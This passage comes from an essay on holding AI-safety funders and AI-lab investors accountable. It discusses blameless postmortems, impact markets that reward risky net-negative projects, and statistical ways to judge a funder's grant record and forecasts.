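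Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks for ways to respond without blame to people who cause harm by accident, and suggests learning from tort law and restorative justice. Restorative justice usually brings the person who caused the harm together with those who suffered it to discuss what happened and what would help. Funders could do something similar by answering critics in public, as Tallinn did when he discussed Anthropic online. He agreed that investing in a company signals approval of it, accepted that his published list of funding priorities was out of date, and passed one critic's objections on to the people revising it.

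### Would repercussions make funders more careful?

Stephen Fowler wanted answers, but he also thought that everyone who had recommended the 2017 grant should lose any say in future decisions about AI safety, because decision-makers who face no repercussions have nothing at stake. He had a point about foundations, since one with a rich donor can make bad grants for years and still have money to give away. A company that keeps making bad products loses its customers.

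One reply was that these funders already had their lives at stake, since they believed AI might kill everybody, but that is a poor substitute for accountability. Suppose a project adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. The funder's own risk of dying from it is about the same as from driving a few hundred miles, which most people would do for a good enough reason. But with eight billion people alive, the project's risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

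Another participant thought Fowler was looking for scapegoats, and pointed to the "blameless postmortems" that Google's engineers write after serious outages. The engineers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. The practice began in medicine and aviation, where mistakes can kill, because people who expect punishment hide their errors. The participant added that someone who starts by assuming the grantmakers were morally at fault may never find out if that assumption is wrong.

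This applies well to the OpenAI grant. Outsiders most need to know what Karnofsky learned as a director and what he argued for, and they depend on him and his former colleagues to tell them. Threatening to exclude those people gives them a reason to say nothing.

But blameless reviews work at Google because a manager can look at the records, order changes and make the engineers take part. Nobody can make Moskovitz or Tallinn attend a review, and one of Fowler's defenders asked whom Karnofsky was accountable to. If independent donors' decisions get a blameless review only when the donors want one, many of those decisions will get no review.

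Fowler's own proposal has the same weakness. No one can dismiss an independent donor, and even his defender thought it very unlikely that people in AI safety could remove leaders whose foundation paid for so much of their field. But they can decide whose judgment to trust. A researcher can turn down a job that a funder recommends, and another donor can stop copying the funder's choices. These are repercussions too, and they don't require anyone to establish blame first.

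If such repercussions follow bad results automatically, they may also make funders timid. People notice a grant that goes wrong, but rarely a good project that was never funded. If a foundation loses its reputation over one failed bet but loses nothing by rejecting ten promising ones, it will learn to back dull projects. One participant therefore suggested treating wasted money leniently and punishing only funders who backed something that was clearly likely to do harm when they funded it.

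Another suggestion was to look at how a leader treated people who disagreed. A leader who says that a decision is close and explains why others might oppose it has behaved well even if it turns out badly, but one who uses their influence to make critics look foolish deserves more blame when the critics prove right. This test is useful because observers can apply it before anyone knows the result.

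### Paying for good results

Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* describes a scheme that deliberately rewards results. For example, someone needs $1 million to carry out a plan to end malaria in Senegal. Investors provide the money by buying impact certificates, which are shares in the project's future good effects. If the plan works, a charitable foundation buys the certificates and the investors make a profit. The foundation pays only for success, so investors have to predict which projects will succeed.

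*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out a serious flaw in such schemes. Investors' certificates end up worthless whether a project achieves nothing or causes a disaster, so investors have no financial reason to care which happens.

Suppose a project costs $60,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good, a 20% chance of doing $2 million worth of harm and a 70% chance of doing nothing. Its expected effect on the world is 0.1 × $1 million − 0.2 × $2 million, a loss of $300,000. But the certificates will sell for $1 million if the project succeeds, so they are worth $100,000 at the start. An investor who pays the $60,000 can expect a profit of $40,000, even if everybody agrees the project should never happen.

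Shares in an AI lab create much the same incentive. Investors can make fifty times their money if the lab succeeds, as DeepMind's investors did, but they usually lose no more than they put in if it endangers the public. Praising early investors for their foresight adds a second reward for the gambles that paid off, since investors whose equally risky labs failed get no such praise.

Supporters of impact markets had already proposed that the foundation pay no more than the project had seemed to be worth in advance, so a reckless project would earn nothing even if it succeeded. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that this would work. The price depends on whoever is willing to pay most, so one careless buyer could undo the caution of all the others. Hindsight bias would also make a lucky project look as though it had been a good idea from the start.

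In *Going Forward*, Denis replied on behalf of a team building an impact market. He argued that prizes and ordinary financial markets already create the same problem, and that long-running prizes do not seem to routinely cause catastrophes. His team could also manually remove dangerous projects from its market. The experience with prizes is reassuring for malaria projects, but less so for AI labs, where much more money is at stake and no one can delete a company's shares because the company looks dangerous.

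Commenters proposed that investors put down a deposit and lose it if the project did harm. In the example, the chance of harm is 20%, so a $200,000 deposit would cost investors $40,000 on average and wipe out their expected profit. Others preferred compulsory insurance against all of the harm. A sensible insurer would charge at least $400,000 (20% of $2 million), far more than the certificates are worth, so the project would never start.

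Neither remedy can deal with a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to keep the deposit, claim on the insurance or blame the funder. Suppose someone takes a 1% risk of human extinction ten times. There is about a 90% chance that everybody survives (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Anyone alive to review the ten decisions will find that none led to extinction, however reckless they were. Funders can therefore be held to account for this kind of risk only before the result is known.

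### Judging a policy over many decisions

Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving" and expects most of its boldest grants to fail, so a single failure is very weak evidence about its judgment. But the foundation should not be able to excuse every failure on these grounds.

Suppose a good hits-based funder succeeds with 10% of its grants and a poor one with 5%, and that a particular funder seems equally likely to be either. One failed grant lowers the probability that it is a good funder from 50% to 48.6%. A hundred grants provide much more evidence. If ten succeed, the probability rises to 89%, while if only five do, it falls to 16%. So the foundation can reasonably ask critics to look at all its grants together, provided it publishes enough about them for anyone to count the hits.

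Counting successes reveals little about the risk of rare disasters, however. Suppose one funder's grants each carry a 1% risk of disaster and another's each carry a 0.1% risk. The riskier funder has a 37% chance of making a hundred grants without a disaster, and the safer one has a 90% chance. If a funder seemed equally likely to be either one beforehand, a hundred grants without a disaster would make it only 71% likely to be the safer one.

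Recorded forecasts let a reviewer check whether a funder's probabilities were realistic. If a foundation gives each of 40 grants a 5% chance of going wrong in some specific way, such as the grantee abandoning its nonprofit structure, about two should go wrong that way. If eight do, and the grants are unrelated, the foundation was almost certainly too optimistic, because accurate forecasts would produce a result that bad less than once in a thousand times. The forecasts have to concern things people can observe. Nobody can check a forecast that a grant would speed up an AI race by three months, because that depends on what would have happened without the grant.

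The early investments in AI labs are difficult to judge even by this method, because there were only a few of them and each lab affected the others. If a funder backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, the two bets were not independent, because a race between the labs would count against both. Most of the evidence about the funder's judgment would have to come from their other investments and grants.

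In Tallinn's case, that means looking at his general policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that criticism of the policy is fair, even if no single investment made much difference. He said he was open to improving it, as long as any change took into account his arguments that founders can raise money elsewhere and that he will have more to give when safety work needs it most.

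These conditions make the policy hard to test, because almost any investment in a successful lab satisfies them. A better test would be to ask what evidence could lead him to turn a lab down. On Hsu's podcast he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", and gave the example of technical safety research that ended up helping companies build more capable models. If even safety research can backfire, an investor in a lab has even more reason to decide in advance what would count as failure.

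One of Tallinn's critics suggested that he publish his concerns before investing in a company he thought might do more harm than good. Engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for, and its executives would find it harder to ignore the problems he had predicted. If he had published his concerns about Anthropic in 2021, people could now compare them with what the company has done instead of relying on what he remembers thinking.
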